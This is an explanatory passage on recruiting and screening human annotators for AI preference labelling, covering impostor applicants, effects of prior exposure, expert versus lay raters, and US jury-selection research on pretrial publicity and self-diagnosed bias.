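Rare requirements let in a higher proportion of impostors partly because fewer people qualify and more are left who could lie. If a third of the people who don't qualify are willing to lie, and 49 of 100 people qualify, 17 liars make up 26% of those admitted. If only 7 qualify, there are 31 liars, or 82% of those admitted. Those figures are close to the results for women and kayak owners, although people seem to have been less willing to lie about their age.

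The same thing could happen to a developer who wants naive annotators in an experienced workforce. In the first study by Robinson and colleagues, 75% of the standard sample had seen the reasoning test. If a third of those people denied it to get work, half of the applicants who claimed to be naive would be lying. The one-third figure is a guess, since Wessling and colleagues tested lies about pets and religion rather than familiarity, but a claim about familiarity is at least as hard to check as a claim about owning a kayak.

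Impostors also kept pretending after they were admitted. In the study for women, participants made 12 choices between phone cases, and the researchers estimated how much each feature was worth to them, much as a developer fits a reward model to preference data. Women slightly preferred black to pink (pink scored −0.53 relative to black). The 35 men posing as women preferred pink (+1.85), while men who had no reason to pose strongly preferred black (−8.72). The impostors' choices therefore didn't match the preferences of women or of other men. An annotator who has posed as a beginner might also keep answering as she imagines a beginner would.

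### How applicants learn the right answer

In most of these studies the invitation stated the requirement, partly as a courtesy, because workers resent answering unpaid questions only to be turned away. Hiding the requirement doesn't stop people from finding it by trial and error. In an earlier study of burger restaurants, 1,754 people passed a three-question screener, and 149 of them needed several attempts. Another 100 kept trying and never found the right combination of answers. The survey software was set to block repeat entries, but people could get around this by clearing their cookies or switching browsers.

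Workers also tell each other on forums how to pass screeners. Wessling and colleagues reproduce one post that reads "Must be in a romantic relationship to pass screener." But forum users sometimes discourage this sharing. When the researchers offered a $1 bonus for guessing the number of gumballs in a jar, someone soon posted the answer, but other workers criticised the post and a moderator removed it within minutes. Only 3.8% of the 736 participants guessed correctly.

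Hiding the important question among irrelevant ones helps a little, but an applicant who wants the job can claim to own every product on the list. Requiring proof can eliminate most applicants. One of the researchers asked almost 900 people who said they had written more than ten Yelp reviews to provide a screenshot, and all but 33 dropped out. Some of those who left may have been telling the truth but didn't want to make the effort. Screenshots also can't prove that someone has never seen a task.

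Wessling and colleagues recommend asking screening questions in a separate, earlier survey, when people have no reason to lie, and later inviting only those who qualify. An AI developer could run a general survey that includes a question about which chatbots people use, months before advertising a job that depends on the answer. This should greatly reduce lying, but people may still forget that they have seen a task before.

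### Recall probes

A recall probe tests a person's memory instead of relying on her account of it. For example, a developer could show the nurse two answers that have circulated and four new ones, and ask which she recognises. If she also claims to recognise the new ones, her reports of familiarity are not very reliable. Careless people do report exposure they probably never had. Among the Prime Panels recruits who failed the English check, 22% said they had seen the Everest question before, compared with under 7% of those who passed.

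A probe can't detect someone who recognises an answer but doesn't say so. Everyone who takes the probe also sees the material, so the developer can't use those answers afterwards.

A test that is harder to fake compares performance on familiar and unfamiliar questions. The Cognitive Reflection Test includes a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The tempting answer for the ball is 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. Among 100 MTurk workers whom psychologists gave this test, those who had done more studies scored higher (a correlation of 0.23). On new questions with the same structure, scores were practically unrelated to experience (0.04). The experienced workers had apparently learned the puzzles without becoming more reflective.

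An applicant would have to get questions wrong on purpose to hide this kind of familiarity. But a correlation of 0.23 is much too weak to show who has seen the test, and three or four questions per person would be poor grounds for rejecting anyone.

### How repeating a task changes the results

Chandler and colleagues tested the effect of prior exposure most directly. Their participants had completed 12 online tasks for Many Labs, a large project that repeats well-known psychology experiments. The researchers invited them to repeat the tasks after a few days, about a week or about a month. Some got the same version of each task as before, and others got a different version.

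The Association for Psychological Science's *Watch Out for the Experienced Study Participant* reports that the average Cohen's d fell about 23%, from 0.82 the first time participants took part to 0.63 the second. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. The sample needed to detect an effect grows with 1/d², so a researcher using these returning participants would need about 70% more of them.

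The drop was largest among people who switched versions. Someone who has seen both the "diverting" and "pushing" versions of the trolley problem can compare them and may try to be consistent, but the researchers said they had no direct evidence of what caused the drop. If comparison is the cause, the effect may matter less for preference data, because an annotator always sees both answers.

Effects don't always shrink when participants repeat an experiment. Another group of psychologists reran nine well-known experiments on perception, memory and language with MTurk workers, then tested the same workers again three or four days later. Half of the workers saw the same materials the second time, and half saw new ones. None of the nine effects became smaller in either group. Each person went through every condition, and the purpose of the experiments was hard to guess, so returning participants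 had less to exploit.

### Why a smaller effect can mean a better label

A 23% smaller effect does not mean that judgement was 23% worse. In the Everest experiment, people first say whether the mountain is higher or lower than an implausible height, either 2,000 or 45,000 feet, and then give their own estimate. Those who saw the low number give lower estimates.

Suppose the two groups guess 10,000 and 40,000 feet on average, and a quarter of each group then looks up the answer, which is about 29,000 feet. When everyone returns, those people give the correct answer and the rest repeat their first guesses, so the averages become 14,750 and 37,250 feet. The gap shrinks from 30,000 feet to 22,500, which makes the experimental effect 25% smaller.

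Similarly, in the disease-outbreak problem, people choose differently depending on whether the options mention lives saved or lives lost, even though the numbers are identical. A participant who has seen both versions and noticed that they are equivalent might choose consistently, which would weaken the effect and improve the decision.

Psychologists usually want to learn about the participants, so anything the participants have already learned about the task interferes with the study. A developer collecting preference labels mostly wants to learn about the outputs. For example, a nurse who has looked up the dose would be a better annotator, but a worse subject for an experiment on how nurses react to a confident wrong answer.

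None of these experiments measured the accuracy of preference labels, so they can't show that exposed annotators are better on average either. Some returning participants may simply have been bored. To find out whether exposed annotators label more accurately, a developer would have to compare them with naive annotators on pairs with trusted answers.

### When exposure spoils a label

Some labels, though, can only come from someone who hasn't seen the material before. If the company wants to know whether a worried parent would understand the answer on a first reading, the nurse can't provide that label, however careful and honest she is, because she has already read the answer. The same goes for whether a joke is surprising or an opening paragraph makes someone want to read on.

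Gold items have the same weakness as the bat-and-ball puzzle, because an applicant who remembers the correct choices from a previous attempt, or found them on a forum, can pass without the skill the items are meant to test. The developer can exclude applicants known to have seen the items, but writing new, equally difficult items is probably better because it also works when the developer doesn't know who has seen the old ones.

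A third problem is that annotators may know the purpose of the study. If the recruiter told the nurse that the company hopes its new version will win, she may favour whichever answer looks new. Hiding the models' names, as PLLuM's developers did, makes it harder to favour the new version and doesn't require excluding any annotators, but some people will still recognise a model by its style.

Familiarity with how language models write can be useful. Russell and colleagues (2025) found that frequent users of language models are good at detecting AI-written text. A developer who wants to know whether a chatbot's essays sound human should not exclude heavy users, because they are the most likely to notice when an essay doesn't. Heavy users are more of a concern when a developer compares its own chatbot with a competitor's, because they may be able to tell which chatbot wrote each response.

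A general question such as "Have you done this kind of work before?" can't separate these cases. It would exclude the heavy user from the essay project and admit a beginner who has heard which version is supposed to win.

### Whether months of labelling change a person's preferences

Most annotators get their heaviest exposure from the job itself. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert says it is an open question how repetitive labelling shifts a person's preferences. The experiments above don't settle this because Chandler and colleagues had people repeat tasks only once, while Robinson and colleagues compared different people at one point in time. The experienced workers in the Robinson study may have been different from the start.

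A shift towards the company's taste would do little harm to labels that apply company policy. But an annotator who is supposed to represent parents no longer does so if, after six months, they can't stand a cheerful opening sentence that most parents would like. Lambert also asks whether professional crowdworkers follow the preferences in their instructions or their own values, and a shift would be hard to interpret without knowing that.

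A developer could test this fairly cheaply by hiring a group of new annotators and randomly choosing half of them to start at once while the other half waited three months. Both halves would then judge the same pairs, which should be new to everyone because annotators who had seen them before might just remember their earlier choices. If the people who had been labelling picked the longer answer in 60% of pairs and the others did so in 50%, the work itself would be the likely cause, provided that few people had quit in the meantime.

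## Selecting for expertise

A nurse who has never seen the chatbot, its answers or anyone's labels may still not know the right dose of paracetamol for a feverish child. The company can check by looking at her credentials, giving her a test, or measuring how often she has agreed with other annotators, but each method lets some poor judges through.

### Credentials

A nursing licence is quick to verify and much harder to fake than a self-reported claim. It shows that examiners once tested the annotator's knowledge of medicine, but not that the annotator has read the current dosing guide or can compare two chatbot answers. James says domain experts are often essential for material such as legal text, where they apply specialised concepts consistently, but notes that experts still vary. For general tasks such as labelling sentiment, pooled labels from non-experts can also be reliable.

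Requiring a credential can also exclude people who would do the work well. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) describes two medical labelling tasks given to annotators from a professional annotation company, because the labels depended on explicit patterns in the text and fixed categories. All the annotators had a bachelor's degree and at least two years of annotation experience, and had to show competence in a pilot round. At least four out of five chose the same label for 80% of the items in one task and 61% in the other. These figures measure consistency among the annotators, and doctors might have chosen different labels. Comparing two chatbot answers about a child's fever also depends less on fixed rules, since no guideline can anticipate everything a chatbot might write.

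### Qualification tests

Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, tried to find good judges of text summaries among 200 MTurk workers, all with more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rating of at least 99%. After some training, the workers judged three summaries on six yes-or-no criteria, such as grammaticality and faithfulness to the article, and the researchers compared the answers with their own. Workers who made at most one mistake went on to an "endurance task", about an hour of rating summaries, which they only had to finish to pass.

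| Stage | Workers left |
|---|---|
| Entered | 200 |
| Passed an attention check | 138 |
| Made at most one mistake on the test | 26 |
| Finished the endurance task | 12 |
| Finished the 30 final tasks within a week | 8 |

In the final tasks, workers rated from 1 to 5 how much of the information in one summary also appeared in another. Agreement among the eight who finished, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.534, compared with 0.080 among 276 workers who hadn't gone through the procedure. Alpha corrects for chance as kappa does, and works for any number of annotators.

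The eight workers' high agreement did not establish that they were right. On 50 randomly chosen questions, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.03 with those of a group of experts, where 1 would mean the same ordering and 0 no relationship. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.61 to 0.65, so the workers' ratings may have matched the experts' fairly well or tended to reverse their order. The experts' ratings weren't just noise, because ratings by OpenAI's GPT-4 had a correlation of 0.83 with them (0.41 to 0.96).

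The result may have been poor because the test and the work required different skills. Someone who can spot a grammatical mistake may be bad at estimating how much two summaries overlap. A qualification test for the nurse should therefore consist of pairs of chatbot answers like those she will judge, including some where the dangerous answer is better written.

Luck also has a large effect on who passes a test this short and strict. Someone who is right 90% of the time has a 45% chance of making at most one mistake in 18 answers. Zhang and colleagues spent $514 to find their 12 workers, or about $43 each, which would be cheap for a long project if the workers were accurate.

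Gold items also need a reliable source. When three researchers did the endurance task, their kappa reached only 0.27, while the best pair of workers reached 0.55. *Thomson* (2026), a report on training language models, warns that inconsistent experts produce unreliable gold labels, and recommends checking the guidelines for gaps before experts spend time on them. If a developer kept only the items on which its experts agree, the test would be easier than the real work.

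### A record of past agreement

Platforms record whether earlier clients accepted a worker's output. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 62 people with near-perfect records failed a check that only required them to follow a highlighted instruction. The study also shows how workers who fail such checks can keep high ratings. The researchers did not reject the work of anyone who failed, so those 62 workers could take their 99% ratings to the next client.

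Workers' labels are a more informative record. Zhang and colleagues applied MACE, a statistical model that estimates each worker's competence from a set of annotations, to the 276 unscreened workers. Keeping the 19% with the highest estimates raised alpha from 0.080 to 0.380, and the correlation with the experts was 0.10, again with a very wide interval. A stricter cutoff raised alpha to 0.754, but it kept under 8% of the workers and left 12 of the 30 tasks without any labels.

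Filtering by agreement also favours annotators who share a mistake, such as the old dose that the two nurses from one hospital relied on. If seven out of ten nurses use the old dose, each of the seven agrees with six of her nine colleagues on pairs where it changes the choice, while each of the other three agrees with only two. The filter would therefore remove the three nurses the company needs. Screening with gold items from the current dosing guide would keep them.

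### Professional translators and crowdworkers

In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) compared expert and lay ratings of translations on a large scale. They used two sets of news articles, one translated from English to German and the other from Chinese to English, with ten translations of each text. Most of the translations came from software, but professional translators had written some. Crowdworkers rated every segment from 0 to 6, as did six professional translators per language pair. A separate group of six professionals marked each error and its severity, with five penalty points for most major errors and one for most minor ones.

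| Human translation | Rank by crowd, 0–6 scale | Rank by professionals, 0–6 scale | Rank by professionals, marked errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| German, version A | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| German, version B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| German, paraphrased | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| English, version A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| English, version B | 7 | 2 | 2 |

The first two columns of ranks are the cleanest comparison because both groups used the same scale. Only the professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation. The crowd's average scores for the German translations ranged only from 4.85 to 5.31, while the professionals' ranged from 3.32 to 5.16. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) describes an earlier project in which crowdworkers gave machine translations higher scores than professional translators did and corrected very little in them.

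Freitag and colleagues also looked at the original ratings from WMT, the evaluation campaign that supplied the texts. For Chinese to English, the WMT crowdworkers' system rankings correlated negatively with rankings based on the professionals' error scores. The crowdworkers compared each translation with an English reference translation rather than the Chinese text, so the rating method may explain the disagreement as much as the choice of raters does.

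The paraphrased German translation is an example of a shared error. Its writers deliberately moved away from the wording and sentence structure of existing translations. Freitag and colleagues think crowdworkers marked it down because they prefer literal translations, which are easier to check. But it ranked worst, last out of ten, with WMT's English-to-German raters, who were researchers and translators. Having a relevant job evidently didn't prevent the error, although WMT's method was different here too.

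### Trained readers and general readers

Expert and lay readers can also have opposite preferences on the same pairs. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), writers from leading American MFA programmes in creative writing and AI models both imitated 50 well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. The models either received a prompt with examples or were first fine-tuned (trained further) on one author's complete works. In blind comparisons, 28 MFA-trained readers and 516 college-educated general readers chose between a human passage and an AI passage.

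| How often readers chose the AI passage | MFA-trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted AI, closer to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| Prompted AI, better written | 27% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned AI, closer to the author's style | 74% | 80% |
| Fine-tuned AI, better written | 58% | 70% |

The percentages for prompted AI were converted from the published odds ratios, which make the differences look larger. For example, an odds ratio of 8.16 corresponds to the 74% in the table, because it is the odds of choosing the AI passage (0.74/0.26) divided by the odds of choosing the human one (0.26/0.74).

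A reward model trained on general readers' choices would therefore learn to prefer the prompted AI's writing to the MFA writers', while one trained on the MFA readers' choices would learn the opposite. When the AI was fine-tuned, both groups had the same preference and differed only in how strong it was. The MFA-trained readers were also much more consistent, with a kappa of 0.41 for the quality of prompted passages, compared with 0.08 for general readers.

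The expert readers, though, were the same 28 people who had written the human passages. None of them judged their own work, but they may have favoured the kind of prose their programmes taught them to write.

### Lay error or a different taste

If an expert and a lay person disagree on a question of fact, such as a drug dose or what a Chinese sentence means, they can't both be right.

In a study of literary quality, Chakrabarty and colleagues found that MFA-trained readers were less likely to choose passages that an AI detector scored as more machine-like, and that clichés explained about 16% of this effect. General readers were not less likely to choose such passages. They may have missed the clichés, or noticed them and not minded. Either way, if a company wants stories that the public will enjoy, general readers' choices are the better evidence.

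The paper describes the general readers' choices as a distinct pattern of preference rather than noise. This is convincing for writing quality, where their 57% is clearly above the 50% expected from chance. It is much less convincing for style, where their 51% and kappa of 0.10 are about what one would see if most readers were guessing. The style question was also closer to a matter of fact, because readers had the author's original passage in front of them.

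When a lay annotator disagrees with an expert, one way to separate error from taste is to show the annotator the information the expert used and ask again. A parent who switches to the safer answer after seeing a dosing guide had made a mistake, while a reader who still prefers a passage after learning that it is full of clichés has different taste. Some people will switch out of deference, so it would help to present the information without mentioning the expert's choice.

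Hate speech is difficult to classify. Waseem (2016) compared labels from feminist and anti-racist activists with labels from crowdworkers, and found the crowdworkers more likely to call a tweet hateful. Their additional "hateful" labels are errors if the dataset should follow the activists' definition of hate speech, but not if it should record what ordinary users find hateful.

Legal work raises both kinds of question, because a memo can cite the wrong statute or be dull. *JudgmentBench* (2026) collected 1,530 pairwise preferences from 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. It compares preferences with scores from a marking scheme. It does not compare lawyers with lay people, but its materials would suit that comparison because each task has answers deliberately generated to be excellent, good or intermediate. Giving the same pairs to lay people would show how often they could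 tell the levels apart.

### Replacing one expert with several lay annotators

Chakrabarty and colleagues paid MFA-trained readers $75 for ten comparisons of writing quality, or $7.50 per comparison. General readers earned about $15 an hour. If a general reader takes six minutes to read two passages and explain the choice, each comparison costs $1.50, so one expert comparison costs as much as five from general readers.

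Suppose each of the five is right with probability p, independently of the others. The majority is right if at least three of them are, which has probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If five lay annotators judge independently and each is right 65% of the time, their majority vote is right about 76% of the time. They would therefore match one expert with that accuracy, and it would take eleven of them to match an expert who is right 85% of the time. Voting lowers accuracy when annotators are wrong more often than not. If each of the five is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 32% of the time.

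An average accuracy of 65% can conceal a mix of pairs that annotators usually get right and pairs they usually get wrong. Suppose each annotator is right on 90% of the easy pairs, which make up half the set, and on only 40% of the rest, where the worse answer is more fluent. Each annotator then averages 65%. A majority vote of five is right on 99% of the easy pairs and 32% of the hard ones, which is also 65% overall, so paying for five annotators gains nothing. With eleven annotators, the majority's accuracy falls to 62%. With a very large number it approaches 50%, because the majority is almost always right on the easy pairs and almost always wrong on the hard ones.

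The five annotators in this example never see each other's labels, but most of them make the same error because the same fluent wording misleads them. A free but accurate translation may have misled the crowd workers in the study by Freitag and colleagues in a similar way. If lay annotators share a mistake like this, one annotator who can read Chinese is more useful than any number who can't.

Hard items can mislead people in different directions. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports a test in which crowdworkers labelled the ten texts that language models had agreed on most and the ten they had agreed on least. The chance that two crowd labels differed was 14 percentage points higher for the second set. Voting will still help if the extra disagreement is random, but not if a large group is making one mistake and a smaller group another. A developer can tell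 which is happening by buying expert labels for a sample of hard pairs and checking whether the lay majority matches them more or less often than a single lay annotator does.

### Where experts fall short

Experts have their own habits. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed two sets of choices between AI-written answers to scientific questions: 12,249 comparisons by 102 researchers, and 169 comparisons by 31 annotators with PhD-level training. It estimates how much more or less often an expert chose an answer when the amount by which it exceeded the other answer on some feature increased by one standard deviation (a typical amount).

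| Feature | Researchers | PhD annotators |
|---|---|---|
| More varied sources | +1.8 points | +11.7 points |
| More citations in total | −3.5 points | −6.5 points |
| Greater length | −1.2 points (not significant) | +21.4 points |
| Citations that don't match the reference list | Not measured | −10.1 points |

Hou and colleagues conclude that even experts sometimes judge citations lazily or by rules of thumb. The figures don't quite prove this, because penalising citations that don't match the reference list is sensible, and an answer with fewer citations might be easier to read. The results are also correlations, so the longer answers may have been better in ways the analysis didn't capture. Still, longer answers had a 21-point advantage among PhD annotators, which is a good reason to include padded answers in the qualification test for experts too.

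Hou and colleagues point out that projects often give experts few criteria because they assume a specialist knows what matters, which leaves room for personal standards. In Freitag and colleagues' study, the harshest professional gave Chinese-to-English translations an average of 6.27 penalty points and the most lenient gave 3.50, although their workloads were similar. Harshness matters less in preference data, because a strict annotator is strict with both answers. But disagreement about which faults are serious can still lead annotators to choose different answers. For example, one of the professionals rating German translations barely used the category for awkward style.

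Expert ratings are more reliable when averaged than they are individually. The professionals who used the 0–6 scale and those who marked errors mostly agreed about which translation systems were better. For individual segments, the rank correlation between the two methods was only about 0.5, meaning they ordered roughly three-quarters of pairs the same way, ignoring ties. An average over a thousand segments is enough to choose between two chatbots, but a reward model is trained on individual choices, so it needs many of them even when experts supply the labels.

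### The expertise problem

The nurse may be excellent on doses and no better than anyone else on tax law. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, call the difficulty of learning from such people the expertise problem: the reliability of a judgement depends on both the annotator and the part of the task. They represent this by adding a number β to the formula for paired comparisons, so that

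P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (r_i − r_j)))

where β varies with the annotator and the pair. Take two answers whose scores differ by 1. An annotator with a β of 3 chooses the better one 95% of the time, one with a β of 1 does so 73% of the time, and one with a β of 0.1 is practically guessing, at 52%. The nurse might have a β of 3 for paracetamol and 0.1 for capital gains. The standard formula treats all her choices as equally reliable.

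Daniels-Koch and Freedman tested the effect with four simulated teachers, each an expert in a different region of the task. A learning program had to balance a pole on a cart or make a simulated figure walk, using only the teachers' comparisons of its attempts. They sent each comparison either to a random teacher or to the one with the highest β.

| Average final reward over five runs (± standard deviation) | Random teacher | Best teacher |
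|---|---|---|
| Balancing the pole | 396 ± 338 | 756 ± 334 |
| Walking | 259 ± 186 | 890 ± 95 |

Routing more than tripled the reward for walking. The result for the pole is less certain because there were only five runs and their results varied widely. Some comparisons fell outside every teacher's expertise, and the researchers tried to avoid these by choosing pairs of similar attempts. This helped slightly with walking but lowered the reward for the pole to 580. Also favoring pairs for which the reward model's predictions were uncertain worked better, with rewards of 939 and 794.

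These figures are closer to an upper limit than a forecast. The simulation used every teacher's exact β, which Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge can't be observed directly in a real person. Their formula also leaves out shared errors. A low β makes a teacher guess, but never makes her prefer the worse answer more than half the time, so the simulation couldn't reproduce the way fluent wrong answers misled the five lay annotators.

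A developer would have to estimate expertise separately for each subject, which takes many gold items. If a 50-item test covers five subjects equally, each subject gets ten items. An annotator who is right 80% of the time in every subject has a 12% chance of scoring six or lower in any given subject, and about a 47% chance of doing so in at least one. If the developer stopped sending her questions in subjects where she scored that low, it would often exclude her from questions she could answer well. It could write more items for subjects where mistakes are dangerous, such as children's doses, and use broader tests for the rest.

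## What jury research shows about exposure and self-declared impartiality

Courts have had to choose between these two rules for much longer than AI developers have. A court can exclude everyone who has heard of a case, or only the people who can't judge it on the evidence. American courts do the second, and they rely heavily on what potential jurors say about themselves. During questioning before the trial, known as *voir dire*, the judge or a lawyer asks people who have read about the case whether they can set aside what they read and be fair.

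### The American rule

The modern rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Irvin v. Dowd* (1961). Leslie Irvin stood trial for murder in an Indiana county of about 30,000 people, where newspapers had reported that he had confessed to six killings. The trial court called 430 people and excused 268 because they had fixed opinions about his guilt. Eight of the twelve jurors who served thought he was guilty, but all eight said they could still be impartial.

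The justices threw out Irvin's conviction, but not because the jurors had heard of the case. They wrote that a juror may start with an opinion if he can lay it aside and decide on the evidence in court. An important case interests almost everyone nearby, including the people best qualified to serve, so a rule against any prior opinion would be impossible to meet. The justices accepted that Irvin's jurors were sincere but gave little weight to their assurances of impartiality. They thought that people often declare themselves fair because they are required to answer in front of others.

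In *Patton v. Yount* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Jon Yount, a teacher who had confessed to killing a student, even though most potential jurors at his second trial knew about the case. That trial took place four years after the first. Of the 163 people questioned about the case, 161 had heard of it and 126 said they would carry an opinion into the jury box. The Court called the fact that most people remembered the case "essentially irrelevant" and asked instead whether the jurors' opinions were too fixed for them to judge fairly. It left the decision about whom to believe largely to the trial judge, who had watched the jurors answer. Their answers were probably hard to assess, since one alternate juror seems to have said yes to almost every question.

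Seven years later, in *Mu'Min v. Virginia* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that a judge doesn't have to ask what jurors have read. Sixteen of the 26 prospective jurors in the first round had heard about the murder. The judge asked them as a group whether they could be impartial, and only one said no. The majority agreed that questions about the content of the news might help, but held that the Constitution requires such questions only if omitting them would make the trial fundamentally unfair. This is a legal minimum, and a developer is free to ask more.

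The court that tried Jeffrey Skilling, a former chief executive of the collapsed energy company Enron, sent 400 prospective jurors a 77-question form and then questioned the remaining candidates one at a time. The judge dismissed one woman despite her promise to follow the law, because her other answers and her manner suggested that she couldn't be fair. In *Skilling v. United States*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2010) repeated that impartiality "does not require ignorance" and found that the jury had been fair. But 14 of the 16 jurors and alternates had said they paid little attention to news about Enron, so the jury had fairly little exposure to the coverage anyway.

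The majority also took Skilling's acquittal on nine of 28 counts as a sign that the screening had worked. This is weak evidence, because a jury biased against a defendant can still acquit him where the case is thin, just as an annotator who favours one company's chatbot may mark it down when its answer is plainly worse. Justice Sotomayor, who disagreed with the majority about the jury, noted that the prosecutors had put little emphasis on those nine counts in their closing argument.

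In all four cases, the justices allowed informed people to serve unless they were biased. But they left the test for bias mostly to the jurors' own statements and the judge's impression of them.

### Whether exposure changes verdicts

Most of the evidence comes from mock jurors, volunteers who read news stories and then give a verdict on a recorded or simulated trial. Bakhshay, Daftary-Kapur and colleagues (2021) summarise it for the Supreme Court in *Brief of Amici Curiae in Support of Respondent*. They are psychologists who study bias and trauma, but they wrote the brief in support of the Boston Marathon bomber, Dzhokhar Tsarnaev.

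A meta-analysis by Steblay and colleagues (1999) combined 44 studies with 5,755 participants. It found that people who had seen negative publicity about the defendant were more likely to find the defendant guilty than people who had seen less or none. *The impact of pretrial publicity on perceptions of guilt*, a master's thesis at Purdue University, combined 98 measured effects and found that publicity against the defendant was associated with more belief in guilt, and publicity in the defendant's favour with less.

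The size of the effect in the Purdue analysis varied with factors such as the type of crime, the medium, the delay before the verdict and what the comparison group had read. It also differed between individual jurors and whole juries, and between published and unpublished research. A single average would therefore be a poor guide to the effect in a new situation, and an average of published studies alone could be misleading.

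Bakhshay and colleagues also describe how the bias may work. Carlson and Russo (2001) found that mock jurors interpret each piece of evidence in favour of the side they already think is ahead. Similarly, an annotator who has heard that the second answer is better might read a vague sentence in that answer generously and the same sentence in the other answer as a mistake.

Emotional publicity seems to have a longer-lasting effect on jurors than factual publicity. Kramer and colleagues (1990) showed nearly 800 mock jurors one kind or the other, and found that a twelve-day delay reduced the effect of the factual publicity but not the emotional.

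Jon Bruschke, a communication researcher, thinks that psychologists have greatly overstated the effects of pretrial publicity. In Cal State Fullerton's *The Jury's Still Out on the Effects of Pretrial Publicity*, he argues that several features of laboratory studies inflate these effects. For example, real defendants often wait six months to two years for a trial, while mock jurors wait weeks at most. He cites an experiment in which people read three front-page stories that named a criminal 17 times. Two weeks later, only one person could recall the name.

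In a study of all federal murder trials over three years, Bruschke found equal conviction rates in cases with heavy publicity and cases with none. The highest rate was in cases with a little publicity. But heavily publicised cases differ from others in many ways, and Bruschke suggests that publicity may bring a defendant more resources. If better lawyers offset a jury's hostility, the conviction rates would look the same.

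Bruschke, Gonis and colleagues (2016), in *The influence of heterogeneous exposure and pre-deliberation queries on pretrial publicity effects*, also report that roughly equal numbers of earlier studies found an effect, no effect or mixed results. This split is weak evidence against an effect, because publicity could have a real but modest effect that many of the studies were too small to detect. If each study had a one-in-three chance of detecting it, about two-thirds would miss it.

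*Examining pretrial publicity in a shadow jury paradigm* (Daftary-Kapur and colleagues, 2014) is probably the best reply to the complaint about artificial conditions. Its mock jurors followed a real trial, and 115 of them were community members who had come across the news coverage in ordinary life. According to Bakhshay and colleagues, the amount and slant of the coverage affected both these people and those who read it as part of the study, even though the trial took place 14 months after the crime. However, the community members had chosen their own news, so some may have read hostile stories because they already disliked the defendant.

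Slanted publicity can change people's judgements, but researchers still disagree about how much it does so in real trials. Bruschke himself says nobody can claim that it always matters or that it never does.

### When exposed and unexposed people talk

In *Your Bias is Rubbing Off on Me*, Ruva and Coy tested whether discussing a case corrects jurors' biases, using 495 mock jurors on 96 juries. Some juries contained only people who had read the same kind of publicity, and others were mixed. Before deliberating, jurors who had read stories against the defendant were the most likely to vote guilty, and those who had read stories against the prosecution were the least likely.

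Palo Alto University's *Bias in the eye of the beholder* reports that, after discussion, jurors who had read stories against the defendant no longer differed significantly in their verdicts from jurors who had read nothing about the case. Both groups had become more lenient. But on mixed juries, people who had read stories against the prosecution passed their bias on to people who had read nothing.

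Annotators usually judge alone, so they rarely benefit from deliberation, but they do talk to each other, for example in the chat channels at OpenAI and Anthropic. If a developer bars exposed people from labeling but leaves them in such a channel, they could still influence the data.

### Whether asking people works

A 1991 study suggests that courts can't rely on biased jurors to identify themselves. It tested whether jury selection could work when nearly everyone had seen prejudicial publicity. Mock jurors who admitted that they might find it hard to disregard what they had seen were no more likely to convict than the others, and excluding them didn't remove the effect of the publicity.

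The researchers also asked experienced prosecutors, defence lawyers and trial judges which of the mock jurors they would reject. The people they rejected showed as much bias as the people they kept. This result casts some doubt on the justices' trust in a trial judge's impression of jurors.

Robertson, Yokum and Palmer (2019), in *The Inability of Jurors to Self-Diagnose Bias*, ran a similar test with a civil case. Half of their mock jurors read an irrelevant article, and the other half read one that portrayed the defendant very negatively and would have been inadmissible in court. All of them then answered questions about their impartiality that were based on the Supreme Court's guidance. After watching a 32-minute video of a medical malpractice trial, they decided whether the defendant had been negligent and, if so, set damages for pain and suffering.

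The negative article led to more verdicts against the defendant and higher damages. The great majority of participants said they could be impartial, and people who had read the negative article were no more likely to admit bias than people who had read the irrelevant one. Those who admitted bias were also no more likely to find negligence than those who denied it. After the researchers removed everyone who had admitted bias, people who had read the negative article still awarded much higher damages.

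A made-up example shows why the removal didn't help. Suppose 60 out of 100 people who read the article would find negligence, compared with 45 out of 100 who didn't read it. If ten readers admit bias, and admitting it is unrelated to the verdict, about six of those ten would have found negligence. Removing all ten leaves 54 out of 90, which is still 60%. Bringing the rate down to 45% would require removing about 27 readers, all of whom would have found negligence.

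Robertson and colleagues conclude that jurors' statements provide no evidence of their actual impartiality, which is a little too strong. So few people admitted bias that the comparison between them and the others can't be very precise, and a weak connection between what jurors said and how impartial they were could have gone unnoticed. They also tested only bias from publicity. An annotator who owns shares in the company whose chatbot she is judging might recognise that conflict quite easily.

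A plausible explanation for the failure is that people can correct a bias only if they notice it, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and can adjust their answer. A nurse who read one of two answers last week might not realise that it seems clearer because it is familiar. If she did, she could still correct too little, or so much that she favoured the other answer.

Some people may also know that they are biased and not say so. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote in a separate opinion that a juror may have an interest in concealing bias. An annotator who will lose paid work by admitting bias has an obvious reason to conceal it. Some applicants readily respond to such incentives, as the people who posed as kayak owners did.

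Robertson and colleagues tried asking instead whether *other* jurors who had read the same article would be biased. Participants readily said yes, but insisted that they would be impartial themselves. This question avoids some of the pressure to look fair, but it would exclude too many people for most courts to use. Participants who had read the irrelevant article also thought that others were more likely to be biased, and the researchers couldn't confirm that the new question predicted verdicts any better.

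Warning people about bias doesn't reliably fix the problem either. In *Trial by Tabloid* (2022), mock jurors read about a murder case and, on average nine days later, watched an educational video about bias before the trial. The video didn't reduce the effect of the publicity. *Pretrial Publicity's Effects on Jurors' and Judges' Decisions* (2024), a review of such research, concludes that jurors typically can't ignore what they have read, even though many believe they can.

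### What carries over to annotators

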